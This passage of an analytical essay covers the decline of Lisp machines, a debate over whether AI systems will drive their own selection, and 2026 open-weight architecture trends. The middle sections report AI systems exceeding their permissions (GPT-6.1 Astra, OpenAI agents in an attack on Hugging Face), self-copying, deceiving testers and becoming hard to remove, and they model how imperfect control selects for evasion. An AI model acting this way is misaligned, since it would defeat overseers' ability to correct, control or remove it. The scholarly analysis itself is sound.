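Communications of the ACM's *How the AI Boom Went Bust* blames the bursting of a government-funded bubble of hype. Graylin and colleagues give three reasons for Symbolics's decline. It had already sold a machine to nearly everyone who wanted one and could pay for it. Funding from the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American missile-defence programme, which had supported many of its customers, dried up. Most importantly, in their view, Sun had begun to sell general-purpose workstations that ran Lisp well enough. In 1988 a Symbolics system cost between $36,000 and $125,000,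 while Sun's started at $14,000 and could also run many other programs.

Both Phillips, and Graylin and colleagues, wrote as students at MIT and drew on interviews with people from the industry, so their accounts may reflect those people's grievances. Still, given the sequence of events, workstations better explain why the hardware disappeared. If lost funding had been the only problem, the remaining customers would have kept buying Lisp machines, and Texas Instruments and Xerox, which had other income, could have waited for demand to recover. Instead, both companies left the market, and Symbolics began selling a Lisp processor board for Sun's workstations in 1989. Lisp machines probably disappeared because of cheaper computers, with the funding collapse determining how fast, so this was mostly a fair game in Raup's terms.

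The disappearance of the expert systems is harder to explain by cost. Gill found that many were short-lived because users didn't accept them, developers left, or the organisation's priorities changed, not because they missed their technical or economic goals. A system could do its job at a reasonable cost and still disappear because nobody remained to maintain it. That resembles wanton extinction, although it happened over five years, one organisation at a time, which is slow for a shock.

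Much of the technology survived under other names. *AI memories* points out that programmers now call the core of an expert system a rules engine. Phillips found that by 1999 most of the surviving expert-system companies were applying their methods to particular jobs, such as customer service and network management. Trilogy, founded in 1990, used similar rules to help sales teams configure complicated products, and wrote its software in C++ instead of Lisp. People in the industry told Phillips that they stopped calling a program artificial intelligence once it succeeded. Symbolics's software also outlived its hardware, because an ordinary processor could emulate the company's chips at about their original speed.

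A method that could move to ordinary computers thus outlasted machines that depended on one language and a small group of programmers. But Senator, in *Implications for AI Research*, observes that busts in AI affect research funding and trends as well as commercial investment. A design could therefore remain in use inside business software for years while few researchers work on its successor.

### Where the analogy with fossils fails

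Companies can often see a shock coming and prepare for it, unlike animals facing an asteroid. *A Comparison of the Effects of Random and Selective Mass Extinctions* distinguishes "pulse" extinctions, which are too sudden for populations to adapt while they last, from "press" extinctions, which are slow enough to allow it. A funding collapse may be a pulse. A law that takes effect two years after it passes is closer to a press, and companies can start redesigning their products before the pressure begins. Even partial preparation can change the outcome. With a 20% yearly chance of a shock, A would match B's long-run growth if its owner raised the share of use A keeps in a shock year from 5% to 19%, for example by offering a restricted version that a new law would still allow.

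The chance of a shock also depends on the products. An AI system that spreads quickly has more opportunities to cause an accident that gets it banned, whereas the number of dinosaurs had no effect on the chance of an asteroid strike. A's success could therefore raise the yearly chance above 10.4%. Its developer might also lower the chance by making the system safer, even if that slows its growth in normal years.

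Finally, a withdrawn model can come back if somebody has kept its weights. If a ban ended after a year and all of A's customers returned in the next, A would have lost two years of growth instead of 95% of its use. But customers may not wait. If a ban lasts long enough for them to rebuild their software around a competitor, its effects can persist after it ends, because the returning model has to overcome the competitor's lock-in. Jablonski considers the removal of incumbents, which lets formerly marginal groups expand, an essential effect of mass extinctions.

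## The view that AI systems will come to drive their own selection

The last of the five views is that AI systems' own behaviour, and not only outside forces such as buyers, tests and shocks, will increasingly determine which systems people and machines copy. An AI system could persuade users to keep it, become hard to switch off, help to choose its successor or copy itself to another computer. If such behaviour helps a system to spread, the systems that survive may be those best at getting themselves kept and copied, even if others would serve people better.

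### From competition to selfish behaviour

The best-known argument for this view comes from Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*. Its two premises are that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development and that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour. If both are true, the most influential AI systems will probably be selfish. Hendrycks calls behaviour selfish if it spreads a system's own information, often at the expense of others. Behaviour can be selfish in this sense without any intention, as when a cuckoo lays its eggs in another bird's nest.

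Hendrycks supports the first premise by arguing that AI agents will meet Lewontin's conditions. He expects traits to pass between agents even without developers' help, because agents will imitate earlier agents or design their own successors.

If AI systems meet the conditions, selection occurs, but it may still be weaker than developers' efforts to make their systems safe. Hendrycks argues that competition will make selection the stronger force. A company that checks every decision its AI makes will be slower than a rival that has stopped checking, and companies will hand over more decisions as the systems go for months without a mistake. His historical evidence is that AI has become harder to inspect as it has become more capable. IBM's chess program Deep Blue followed explicit rules in 1997, while today's language models pick up abilities that their developers did not plan or expect.

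The second premise concerns which traits help a system spread. Being useful does, but so does merely appearing useful. If a company has two equally good systems, it is more likely to keep the one so entangled in its daily operations that switching it off would be disruptive. An agent told "don't break the law" has fewer options than one told "don't get caught breaking the law", so the second will sometimes earn more. A careful developer can't prevent this alone, because its restrained agents have to compete with less restrained ones.

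Hendrycks expects the process to be fast because AI generations can be short. If the less restrained kind of agent starts with 1% of the market and leaves 2% more copies per generation than its rival, then by the replicator rule it reaches half the market after about 232 generations. That takes about 19 years if a generation lasts a month, but less than eight months if it lasts a day.

The move from Deep Blue to language models suggests that people will give up transparency for capability, which the economic view also predicts. But it doesn't show that selfish systems beat unselfish ones, as Hendrycks's argument requires. A company that finds its agent has been lying may replace it, so selfishness helps an agent survive only if people don't notice it or don't mind. Hendrycks also accepts that unprecedented global coordination could prevent the competition his argument depends on.

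### Breeders and ecosystems

In April 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published a paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* on "evolvable AI", by which they mean AI systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of deployment can undergo Darwinian evolution. The abstract distinguishes two settings. In a breeder setting, people set the criteria for success and control reproduction. In an ecosystem setting, selection arises from an open environment and human control erodes. They argue that selfish copying in an ecosystem reliably leads to cheating, parasitism and deception, even in very simple systems.

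Their example of an ecosystem is Tierra, a simulated world in which small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. Boudry recounts in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that parasites evolved there, and so did parasites of the parasites. Tierra ran in a closed environment, so its programs could not spread to other computers.

A more recent example is the Darwin Gödel Machine, which keeps an archive of coding agents. It picks one, uses a language model to write a modified version, and tests the new version on programming tasks. Müller and his co-authors think such methods are moving towards an ecosystem. The philosopher Maarten Boudry disagrees, because people chose the programming tests that determine which agents have offspring. A machine can therefore generate all the variation while people still control selection.

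Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argue that breeders might lose control partly because of the trait they are breeding for. Farmers selected cows for milk and maize for size, and neither trait helps the organism escape. AI developers select for cognitive ability, which allows people to control other species. Boudry replies that chess programs have surpassed every grandmaster without becoming harder to control. But a chess program only chooses moves on a board. GPT-6.1 Astra is a closer comparison. It was more persistent but sometimes exceeded its permission, and OpenAI withheld it, as a breeder would.

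The other reason is that imperfect control selects for the ability to evade it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Suppose a million unauthorised copies of an AI system are running, and one has a trait that helps it avoid removal. Each clean-up removes 99% of the ordinary copies, while each resistant copy has a 50% chance of surviving. The survivors then multiply. If the resistant copy survives the first clean-up and its descendants survive at the average rate, the ratio of resistant to ordinary copies rises about 50-fold with each later clean-up. Resistant copies are a large majority after four clean-ups, though a clean-up that removed every copy would end the process.

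This is why the researchers want control over AI reproduction to be complete. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, an announcement from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, adds that the danger doesn't depend on human-level intelligence, and that the rabies virus manipulates its hosts without any intelligence. It also says that AI systems can pass on improvements acquired during use and redesign themselves deliberately, so they don't have to wait for useful random mutations.

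The paper proposes that regulators restrict copying, treat variants of a model as genetic material, and change the conditions of selection so that deception gives no advantage. The institute's announcement calls above all for centralised human control of reproduction. That would be feasible for models on their developers' own servers, but it is too late for published open-weight models, because nobody can recall every copy of the file.

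### Why AI development may be closer to domestication

Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions but argue that one can infer little from this about which traits will spread. They use Godfrey-Smith's idea of "Darwinian spaces", which places populations on several scales instead of sorting them into those that evolve by natural selection and those that don't. A population can therefore meet the minimum conditions and still be a marginal case. The scales include how accurately individuals copy themselves, whether small changes in design produce small changes in fitness, and how far success depends on an individual's own features.

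AI development differs from typical natural selection in several ways. Engineers often make large, planned changes, whereas most biological mutations are small. Companies borrow ideas from competitors, so one system can descend from several lineages. Most importantly, people foresee the effects of their changes and choose which results to keep. OpenAI built GPT-5, for example, whereas under typical natural selection GPT-4 would have made slightly different copies of itself that competed with other models.

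Boudry and Friederich compare this with domestication, which biologists usually define by who controls reproduction. Breeders have produced gentle, obedient dogs by killing aggressive ones or preventing them from breeding. Dog breeding meets Lewontin's conditions, but it produced the opposite of selfishness. They argue that Hendrycks uses a broad definition of selection to show that it applies to AI, but draws a conclusion that holds only for blind selection, where nobody sets the criteria.

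Domesticated AI systems can still be dangerous, because what spreads under domestication depends on what the breeders want. People have bred dogs to fight, and Boudry and Friederich note that an army could breed AI systems to be lethal.

Boudry and Friederich's objection defeats the step from Lewontin's conditions to selfishness, but it is less effective against the claim that competition rewards traits no buyer wants. They concede that markets can produce outcomes nobody intended, but deny that even ruthless competition has to favour the traits that blind selection favours. They compare AI with two other risky technologies, aviation and nuclear energy. Aviation is reassuring because passengers and regulators notice crashes. Customers may never notice that an AI system has made itself appear more useful than it is, so they can't select against it in the same way.

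Eric Drexler, who has long favoured building AI as a set of services, makes a different objection in *The Resource Frame* (AI Prospects, revised January 2026). He argues that selection in AI development acts on parameters, architectures and training procedures, which succeed if they help a system perform its tasks. An animal has to stay alive to reproduce, so evolution shaped all its abilities around survival. A model doesn't have to keep itself running, because its developer can leave it unused for a year and then start it again.

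Drexler argues only that a drive to survive doesn't arise in AI systems by default. He doesn't claim that they are safe or that they can't pursue goals. They can learn goal-directed behaviour from human writing, and some kinds of training or deployment may produce it too. He worries more about selection for pleasing people, which has already produced social media that hold users' attention while weakening their judgement.

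His argument applies to training better than to the market. Dalla Riva's distinction between the two implies that a trait can affect which models a company keeps even if no training objective rewards it. If customers stay with an agent because it has made itself hard to replace, that agent runs for longer. The market can therefore favour persistence without giving any system a desire to persist.

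### The exchange in PNAS

The two sides agree on more than their articles' titles suggest. In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), Boudry calls Darwinian selection a proven mechanism for producing selfish and aggressive creatures, and says it works in software as well as in living things. He and Friederich had already warned that AI systems could be dangerous if they "went feral", that is, reproduced without human supervision. The two sides disagree mainly about how close AI systems are to doing this.

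The debate moved to PNAS in July 2026, with a commentary by Boudry and a response from the original authors, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry. *Reply to Boudry* (2026) argues that even breeding can go wrong, because people can judge a complex AI system only by its outward behaviour and testing may miss a rare but catastrophic failure. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry grants that this is probably true and carries some risk, but points out that dog breeders worked the same way for thousands of years without knowing any genetics.

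If a system passes 10,000 independent trials without a failure, a tester can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000, which still allows up to about 300 failures in a million uses. Dog breeders faced similar uncertainty, but one dangerous dog can do only limited damage, whereas every copy of a model shares its faults. Müller and colleagues are therefore right that breeding AI by its behaviour is risky, but the risk doesn't show that people have lost control of which systems they copy.

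Müller and colleagues argue that an AI system that deceives people gains leverage over them, which it could use to expand its abilities, perhaps until it can reproduce with heritable variation. Boudry replies that deception in biology helps the deceiver survive or reproduce, whereas a deployed language model's future doesn't depend on whether it deceives anyone. He thinks the model's apparent deception only imitates the human behaviour in its training text. In his earlier essay, he had also said that developers retrain models that deceive, so deceptiveness currently lowers fitness.

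Boudry's reply is too strong. A model that misleads its testers may pass a test it would otherwise have failed, and the developer may then release it and build on it. The model need not aim at this outcome, just as the moth in Boudry's own example has no idea that its wings deceive predators. His request for evidence across generations is better justified, because a few deceptive answers don't show that deceptive models are leaving more descendants than honest ones.

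Boudry and Friederich argue that deception can't explain where an AI system's selfishness came from, because the system would need to be selfish already to hide its selfishness from breeders. This is a good objection to a purely evolutionary account. But the selfishness could have come from somewhere else, such as a fault in training, and deception could then protect it from removal.

Müller and colleagues cite reports that AI systems have copied themselves in tests as evidence of how near the danger is. They accept that evolution didn't cause the copying, but say that the copying makes an ecosystem possible. Their original paper had asked whether AI was approaching a "Wuhan moment". Boudry objects that the virus behind COVID-19 came from a lineage with a very long history of selection in wild animals, while AI has always been domesticated. Müller and colleagues reply that they were comparing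 the warnings. They say that people knew how new animal diseases could reach humans and could have regulated those routes more strictly. Boudry doubts that anyone could have known every route.

Researchers cannot tell how near an AI ecosystem is from either a successful self-copying test or the virus's long history. A copy that a researcher deletes the same day has no descendants. But an escaped AI system would start with abilities its developers had given it, so it might not need millions of generations to become hard to remove.

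The final dispute is about precaution. Müller and colleagues cite the 1992 Rio Declaration, under which uncertainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible harm. Some experts think AI could cause society to collapse, so Müller and colleagues want policy to address the worst outcomes within the range of expert opinion. Boudry answers that restrictions can also do harm, as when opposition to nuclear power led to more deaths from fossil fuel pollution. But he is open to a narrower principle for irreversible catastrophes and supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents.

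The practical disagreement is therefore smaller than it appears in the debate. A ban on releasing self-replicating agents would do little harm, because few customers need such agents. Centralised control of all AI reproduction would do much more harm, since it would presumably end the free modification of open-weight models. Precaution is a clearer reason for the ban than for centralised control.

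### Measuring when an AI system could become a lineage

The distinction between breeders and ecosystems is difficult to enforce without a way to tell how close a given system is to the boundary. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose that developers assess five properties:

- whether the system can copy itself or start new instances;
- whether prompts, memories, tools, code or other features persist and pass to later versions;
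- whether it can produce variation, for example by rewriting its instructions or merging models;
- whether rewards, test scores, user engagement or sales favour some variants over others;
- whether it has access to the outside world, for example through a browser or cloud computers.

Rana and Singh would also require developers of high-impact agents to keep lineage records showing where each prompt, memory, set of tools and merged model came from. They would allow an agent's release only if it could not acquire cloud computing or deploy itself without supervision, and if developers could revoke each variant.

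An ordinary coding agent may already have four of the five properties. It can keep notes from one task to the next, rewrite them, compete for customers and use a computer. It would then lack only the ability to start new instances, so this property probably separates the two settings better than the others. Rana and Singh call for measurable thresholds but give no number for any of their conditions. They don't specify, for example, how far an agent's inherited prompts and memories may change before it needs a new assessment. The lineage records would provide the data for setting such a limit.

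### A model of AI that depends on people

If people stopped deliberately breeding AI systems, they might still influence which ones survive by helping some more than others. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) models this possibility mathematically. In the model, each copy of an AI system either provides a service to people ("aligned" behaviour) or uses all its resources to make more copies ("self-directed" behaviour). Aligned behaviour uses a fraction c of the resources a copy could otherwise put into reproduction.

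In each generation, which is one cycle of training and deployment, a shock hits every copy in a lineage at once with probability p. People then restore each aligned copy with probability s and each self-directed copy with probability 1 − s, so s measures how accurately they target their help. A lineage may also be able to restore its own copies. As in the earlier calculation for rare shocks, the lineage with the highest average logarithm of growth outgrows the others in the long run. Helping people can therefore serve as insurance, slowing a lineage's growth in normal times but helping it recover from shocks.

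Suppose people restore copies after shocks but give no rewards in normal times. The share of aligned copies that selection favours is then

f = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s + h) / (2s − 1)

where h is the lineage's capacity to restore itself, relative to people's capacity to restore it. The formula applies when s is above one half. If the result is negative the share is zero, and if it exceeds 1 the share is 1. The table uses a 2% chance of a shock and a 10% cost of helping people.

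| Accuracy of human help (s) | Capacity for self-restoration (h) | Favoured share of aligned copies |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 20% |
| 95% | 0 | 15% |
| 95% | 0.10 | 4% |
| 85% | 0 | 0% |
| 100% | 0.25 | 0% |

Selection favours aligned behaviour in only a fifth of copies, even when people never make a mistake and the lineage depends on them completely. With perfect targeting, this share falls to zero once the lineage's own capacity reaches about a fifth of people's.

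AI systems' dependence on people can disappear in two ways. A lineage may put resources into its own recovery, and once this protects it more per unit of resources than helping people does, selection switches entirely to favoring self-reliance. Or the number of AI copies may grow until people's limited capacity to restore them makes little difference to each one.

People may also stop targeting their help, because evaluating AI systems takes effort while everyone benefits if the systems behave well. In the model, people inherit being careful or careless, and the careful ones die out unless they gain enough from their care and are numerous to begin with. This is the least realistic part of the model, because a government can tax everyone to pay for inspectors, and people can change their habits within a few years instead of over generations.

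Lo and Zhao then examine a penalty in which people restrict the reproduction of systems they judge to be self-directed. They find that the penalty must be strong enough to discourage self-direction, but not so strong that pretending to comply or evading control becomes more attractive than complying.

An example with invented numbers shows how a penalty can be too strong. Suppose a self-directed copy would produce 10 successors, a truly compliant one 8, and one that spends resources on evading inspection 7. Inspectors penalise 90% of self-directed copies, 10% of compliant ones by mistake, and none of the evaders. With a penalty of 1 successor, self-direction is best, with an average of 9.1 against 7.9 for compliance. With a penalty of 5, compliance is best at 7.5. With a penalty of 20, compliant copies average only 6 because of the inspectors' mistakes, and evasion is best at 7. Better inspection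 would widen the range of penalties that make compliance best.

When control ends, selection again favours whatever reproduces fastest, and the alignment that control produced declines unless people continue to reward it in other ways. Suppose lineages that always help people make up 90% of copies when control ends, and helping leaves them with 10% fewer successors per cycle than other lineages. By the replicator rule, their share falls to half after about 21 cycles, which is about five years if a cycle takes three months and 21 years if it takes a year.

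Partial alignment may also not be enough for people to survive. Lo and Zhao assume that aligned activity helps the human population grow and that self-directed activity harms it. In their model, AI that can restore itself may keep expanding while the human population declines. If it can't restore itself, it weakens as the population shrinks, which prevents it from driving that population to zero.

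These bleak results depend heavily on the assumption that people give no rewards in normal times. If they do, selection favours full alignment once (2s − 1)B is at least c, where B is the reward as a fraction of the new copies that one copy can normally finance. With 95% accuracy and a 10% cost, a reward of about 11% is enough. Today's AI companies are closer to this case, since customers pay for service every day and not only after a breakdown. But customers pay for what benefits them, which may differ from what benefits people in general. The values of p, c and s aren't based on data, so the model can't predict when alignment would fail.

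### Who controls copying

The two sides therefore disagree mainly about who controls copying. Developers still control it for closed models. Open-weight models are harder to classify because anyone can copy and modify them. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry think this looks more like ecology than breeding, and that later users may select for engagement or for evading filters even if the original developer selected for obedience. Boudry compares these users to the thousands of farmers who bred medieval crops without a central plan. He thinks the users' varied preferences make it less likely that all AI will converge on one selfish type.

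Computer worms, which are programs that copy themselves from one machine to another, show what happens when control is weaker. They can spread without permission and without being intelligent, and the Morris worm disrupted thousands of computers in 1988. But most malicious software doesn't evolve by itself. Boudry and Friederich class most computer viruses as a marginal case of natural selection because they reproduce without any source of variation. Some viruses can alter their own code, but people write most new kinds.

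Boudry is reassured by the long contest between malicious software and its opponents, which neither side has won permanently. He expects the same if AI systems go feral, with obedient AI helping to hunt them down. The size of large models would help the defenders. A worm may take up only a few kilobytes, whereas a model with 70 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes and needs expensive chips to run at a useful speed. Smaller models would be harder to find. Boudry concedes that feral systems would probably be very hard to eradicate, so they could survive for a long time as a nuisance without ever dominating the market.

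In *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025), Adele Lopez describes chatbot personas that users spread by copying text from their conversations and posting it online. Other people can paste this text into a chatbot to bring up a similar persona. The text can change as people and chatbots reword it, and some versions may spread more than others. The personas spread without anyone copying the model's weights, so controls on copying models would not stop them.

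The people who make these copies are not necessarily acting as breeders. Boudry and Friederich themselves treat the spread of culture that people copy without much reflection as relatively blind evolution. By that standard, personas may evolve more like organisms in an ecosystem than the many-breeders argument suggests. But Lopez's cases are observations of online behaviour, not a controlled comparison. To show selection, researchers would have to find that particular features of the text made people more likely to pass it on. A persona also needs a chatbot to run on, and its developer can retrain or withdraw the model.

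| Case | Who or what makes copies | Main source of variation | Who sets the criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed models | Developers | Engineers | Developers and customers |
| Open-weight models | Anyone with the file | Developers and users | Many separate users |
| Copied personas | Users | Users and chatbots | Often nobody deliberately |
| Computer worms | The worms | Human authors | Nobody, once they are loose |
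| Tierra | The programs | Random changes | Nobody |

Whether AI has left the breeder setting depends on how many successors each unauthorised copy leaves before someone removes it, so an escape alone would not show that it had. OpenAI's agents acted outside their limits in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, but breaking into a computer is different from leaving descendants there. If ten copies escape and each leaves 0.8 successors on average, the line dies out after about 50 copies in total. With 1.2 successors each, the ten become about 62 after ten generations, and their number keeps growing. A line averaging 0.8 could still survive if one of its first 50 copies happened to be better at avoiding removal.

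The clearest sign of an ecosystem would be a population of unauthorised copies that lasted several generations without anyone restarting it, and in which some copies spread faster because of inherited differences that no person had chosen. If the copies that survived clean-ups were harder to remove, and so were their successors, selection would be the likely cause.

AI systems could also gain control of selection without escaping, if a developer let its models design, test and approve their successors. Boudry and Friederich point out that the AI would be planning this selection, so it would not be blind. But if people had stopped setting the criteria, it would no longer resemble selection by a human breeder either. To detect this, a developer could have its staff independently rank a sample of candidate models. If the AI's choices regularly differed from the staff's and the company released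 the AI's choices anyway, people would no longer be deciding which systems had successors.

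## Is one model architecture displacing the others?

No architecture has displaced the transformer, but most new open-weight models no longer use its original form of attention in every layer. Developers have replaced some of that attention with cheaper components, and they disagree about which ones work best. If cost decides which designs survive, these replacements should spread wherever they save money without making the model worse. If early adoption decides, developers should keep to designs that suit existing chips and software. If chance plays a large part, they may settle on a design with no advantage over its rivals.

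Nearly all the evidence comes from open-weight models, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google rarely disclose the architectures of their closed ones.

### What each design costs

In a full-attention layer, the model compares each token with every earlier token. A text of n tokens therefore needs about n²/2 comparisons, which is 50 million for 10,000 tokens and 500 billion for a million. Fichtl, Bohn and colleagues (2025), who surveyed alternatives to full attention, call this quadratic growth a significant bottleneck. The layer also stores two lists of numbers for each token, a key for finding the token later and a value containing the information to retrieve. This store, called the key-value cache, grows with every token.

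A recurrent layer instead keeps a fixed-size summary and updates it as each token arrives. State-space layers, such as those of the Mamba family, and linear attention do much the same. Their computation grows only in proportion to the length of the text, and their memory doesn't grow. But a fixed-size summary can't keep every earlier token as a separate entry, as Raschka points out in *Hybrid attention*. If a user asks for a figure from page 3 of a 500-page document, a full-attention layer can look it up, while a recurrent layer can supply it only if the summary still contains it. Hybrid models therefore use mostly recurrent layers and keep a few attention layers for looking things up.

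Developers can also reduce the computation that attention itself requires. With a sliding window, a layer uses only the most recent tokens, perhaps the last thousand. With sparse attention, a small extra component selects the earlier tokens that seem most relevant, and the layer uses only those.

| Type of layer | What it consults for each new token | Memory as the text grows |
|---|---|---|
| Full attention | Every earlier token | Keeps growing |
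| Sliding window | Recent tokens only | Stops growing once the window is full |
| Sparse attention | Selected earlier tokens | Keeps growing |
| Recurrent or state-space | A summary of fixed size | Constant |

Mixture-of-experts networks reduce computation in a different part of the model, so developers can combine them with any of these layers. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese company MiniMax, describes a model with 229.9 billion weights that uses only 9.8 billion of them for each token. The model needs about as much computation per token as a dense model with 10 billion weights, but the server must hold all 229.9 billion in memory. The design is therefore better suited to a company serving many users on shared hardware than to someone running a model on a laptop.

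An ordinary language model writes 1,000 tokens in 1,000 passes through the network, one token at a time. A text diffusion model that refines all 1,000 tokens together in 50 passes processes 50,000 token positions instead of 1,000. The chip must read the model's weights from memory on each pass, so fewer passes can give a single user a faster answer. A busy server can share each read among many users, so the extra computation may outweigh the benefit of fewer passes.

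### The memory a long text needs

The size of the key-value cache follows from the design:

bytes = 2 × layers × key-value heads × dimensions per head × bytes per number × tokens

A model with 60 layers, 8 key-value heads of 128 dimensions and 2-byte numbers needs 2 × 60 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 245,760 bytes of cache per token, or about 246 GB for a million tokens. The first 2 is there because the model stores both a key and a value, and the heads are parallel copies of the attention step within a layer. If only one layer in four keeps full attention and the rest are recurrent, the cache shrinks to about 61 GB. The summaries of all 45 recurrent layers add only 47 MB if each layer has 32 heads that each store a 128 × 128 grid of 2-byte numbers.

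This memory limits how many users a server can handle. With 640 GB free for caches, a server could hold two conversations of a million tokens each at once with full attention, or ten with the hybrid. At 4,000 tokens, a full-attention conversation needs only about 1 GB, so the saving matters much less. On the economic view, hybrids should therefore spread first among models used for long documents and for agents, which accumulate long records of their own work.

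MiniMax-M2 already reduces its cache by having 48 attention heads share 8 sets of keys and values. Without sharing, the cache would be six times larger, or almost 1.5 TB in the example. This sharing, called grouped-query attention, has spread widely. Raschka's *Attention Mechanism Distribution* finds it or a close variant in 65 of 101 model designs.

Sparse attention saves computation but not memory, because every earlier token must stay in the cache in case it is selected later. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, has 69 linear-attention layers and 24 full-attention layers. In November, Moonshot released K3.1 Pro, which uses sparse attention instead of full attention in those 24 layers. Raschka explains in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* that each of these layers now attends to at most 2,048 earlier tokens at a time. At the end of a million-token text, that is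 about one token in 500. Yet the cache grew from 27 to 33 KiB per token, because the component that selects tokens needs its own small cache.

### What developers used in 2026

Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery* describes the designs of published models. Its 31 entries dated from 26 August to 23 November 2026 divide as follows:

| Attention design | Entries | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Full attention in every layer | 2 | A 33-billion-weight coding model |
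| Sliding windows, with full attention in some layers | 11 | Meta's Muse, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro |
| Sparse or compressed attention, without recurrent layers | 10 | GLM-5.4, Tencent's Hy4, Mistral's trillion-weight model |
| Attention mixed with recurrent, state-space or convolution layers | 8 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 |
| No attention | 0 | |

The gallery is one expert's selection, and a few entries are modified versions of other companies' models, so the exact numbers matter little. They also count designs, not users. Still, 29 of the 31 designs reduce the computing resources that attention needs, as the economic view predicts. That view explains less well why three different methods of doing this are all common. The methods may suit different uses, or developers may not know yet which is best.

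Mixture-of-experts networks come closer to displacing dense ones, with 26 of the 31 entries. The other five entries are dense models with 33 billion weights or fewer. This fits the division that Gundlach and colleagues found in 2025, when dense networks were the most economical choice at the lowest scores. It also fits the difference in memory use, because small models often have to run on machines with little memory, where storing rarely used weights is wasteful.

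Components are spreading between companies faster than whole architectures are replacing each other. Eight of the 31 entries use DeepSeek Sparse Attention, a method from the Chinese company DeepSeek, including models from Tencent, Mistral and Moonshot. Moonshot's linear-attention layer, Kimi Delta Attention, appears in a competitor's model, GLM-5.3-Flash. Three months later, the larger GLM-5.4 used no recurrent layers, so even one developer hasn't settled on a single architecture for its product line. GLM-5.4's cache takes up about 93 KiB per token, compared with 12 KiB for GLM-5.3-Flash.

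This borrowing makes it hard to say at what point the transformer would count as displaced. In *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison*, last updated in April 2026, Raschka remarks on how similar DeepSeek V3 and Llama 4 still are in structure to GPT-2, a transformer from 2019. Kimi K3 resembles GPT-2 less, since nearly three quarters of its layers for relating tokens are recurrent.

### Why MiniMax returned to full attention

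MiniMax adopted a hybrid early with MiniMax-Text-01, which combined linear and full attention, but in October 2025 the company released MiniMax-M2 with full attention in every layer. Haohai Sun, who led the training, explained why in a post that many developers read as a judgment on hybrids.

The first reason was quality. The hybrid had looked as good as full attention on the standard benchmarks of the time. Sun's *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?* reports that a larger version had clear weaknesses in multi-step reasoning. MiniMax designed new tests for this weakness and improved the hybrid until it seemed to match full attention on them, but couldn't tell whether the tests would still predict real performance at a larger scale.

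The second reason was immature software. Linear attention was more sensitive to the low-precision numbers that make models cheaper to run. It also lacked good support for reusing the stored beginning of a conversation (prefix caching) and for having a small model draft tokens that the main model then checks (speculative decoding). Sun thought these problems could be solved. In theory, linear attention takes less computation than full attention after a few thousand tokens, but customers would not benefit from that saving until the problems were fixed.

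MiniMax also tried sliding windows, and its technical report gives the results:

| Test | Full attention | With sliding windows |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 85.5 | 85.6 |
| Mathematics (MATH) | 60.3 | 60.3 |
| Finding common words in 32,000 tokens | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| Finding common words in 128,000 tokens | 90.0 | 72.0 |
| Software repairs (SWE-bench Verified) | 54.7 | 50.2 |
| Customer-service agent, telecoms | 32.5 | 21.0 |
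| Customer-service agent, retail | 62.3 | 67.5 |

The last three rows show results for models after further training on example tasks. The sliding-window version did much worse on very long texts, and its results on shorter texts were mixed. A developer who looked only at the first three rows would have concluded that the sliding-window design saved compute without hurting performance.

But the experiment put the sliding-window design at a disadvantage, because MiniMax converted a model it had already partly trained with full attention. Sun explains that the patterns a network uses to look up earlier tokens form early in training and hardly change afterwards, so the converted model had learned to rely on connections that the new design cut. A model trained with sliding windows from the start might do better, and many developers evidently think so, since this is the most common design in the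 table of recent models. The published comparison also doesn't cover linear attention, for which readers have only MiniMax's account of its earlier hybrid.

In the same month, Moonshot reached the opposite conclusion. In *Kimi Linear*, Zhang, You and colleagues (2025) claim that their hybrid was the first to outperform full attention in fair comparisons, on both short and long texts. A matched comparison like this is the right way to tell a better design from a locked-in one. However, the researchers were testing their own invention, and their model had 48 billion weights, well below the size at which Moonshot later used it.

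Moonshot then scaled the design up almost sixtyfold, to the 2.8 trillion weights of Kimi K3. According to Kimi (2026), the company's launch page, linear attention made prefix caching difficult, and Moonshot wrote the missing code for vLLM, a widely used program for serving models. Moonshot thus removed one of the obstacles on Sun's list within nine months because it considered the work worth paying for. Existing software did favour full attention, as the early-adoption view holds, but the advantage was small enough for one developer to overcome.

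The hybrid layers' contribution to Kimi K3 is less clear. Moonshot claims that the model turns computation into capability about 2.5 times as efficiently as Kimi K2, but credits this to several changes to the architecture, training and data together. The same problem affects most developers' figures. Ling 2.5's developers reported that their model, also a hybrid, ran at 3.5 times the speed of Kimi K2 on texts of 32,000 tokens, but Raschka notes that this compares two complete systems, not two kinds of attention.

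MiniMax's return to full attention didn't last either. VentureBeat reported in May 2026 that its next model, M3, would use a new form of sparse attention, and M3's successor, released in October, uses it in all 60 layers. Sparse attention avoids the main fault of the sliding windows, because the model can still reach any earlier token. MiniMax's two changes fit the economic view fairly well. It used full attention while the cheaper designs made its agents worse, and switched once it had a cheaper design that it considered good enough.

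### How much the order of events mattered

MiniMax's post could have had a larger effect than its evidence justified. Torsten Scholak's team was building hybrids when the post appeared, and in *Trouble in LA LA Land* (2025) he describes wondering whether they were about to waste their computing budget on a dead end. He updated the article a day later to take account of Moonshot's Kimi Linear. If Moonshot had published a year later, some teams like his might have given up on hybrids, leaving less software for the next team to use. Chance works the same way in Arthur's model. But Scholak's article is a single case, and Moonshot would presumably have continued with its own design anyway.

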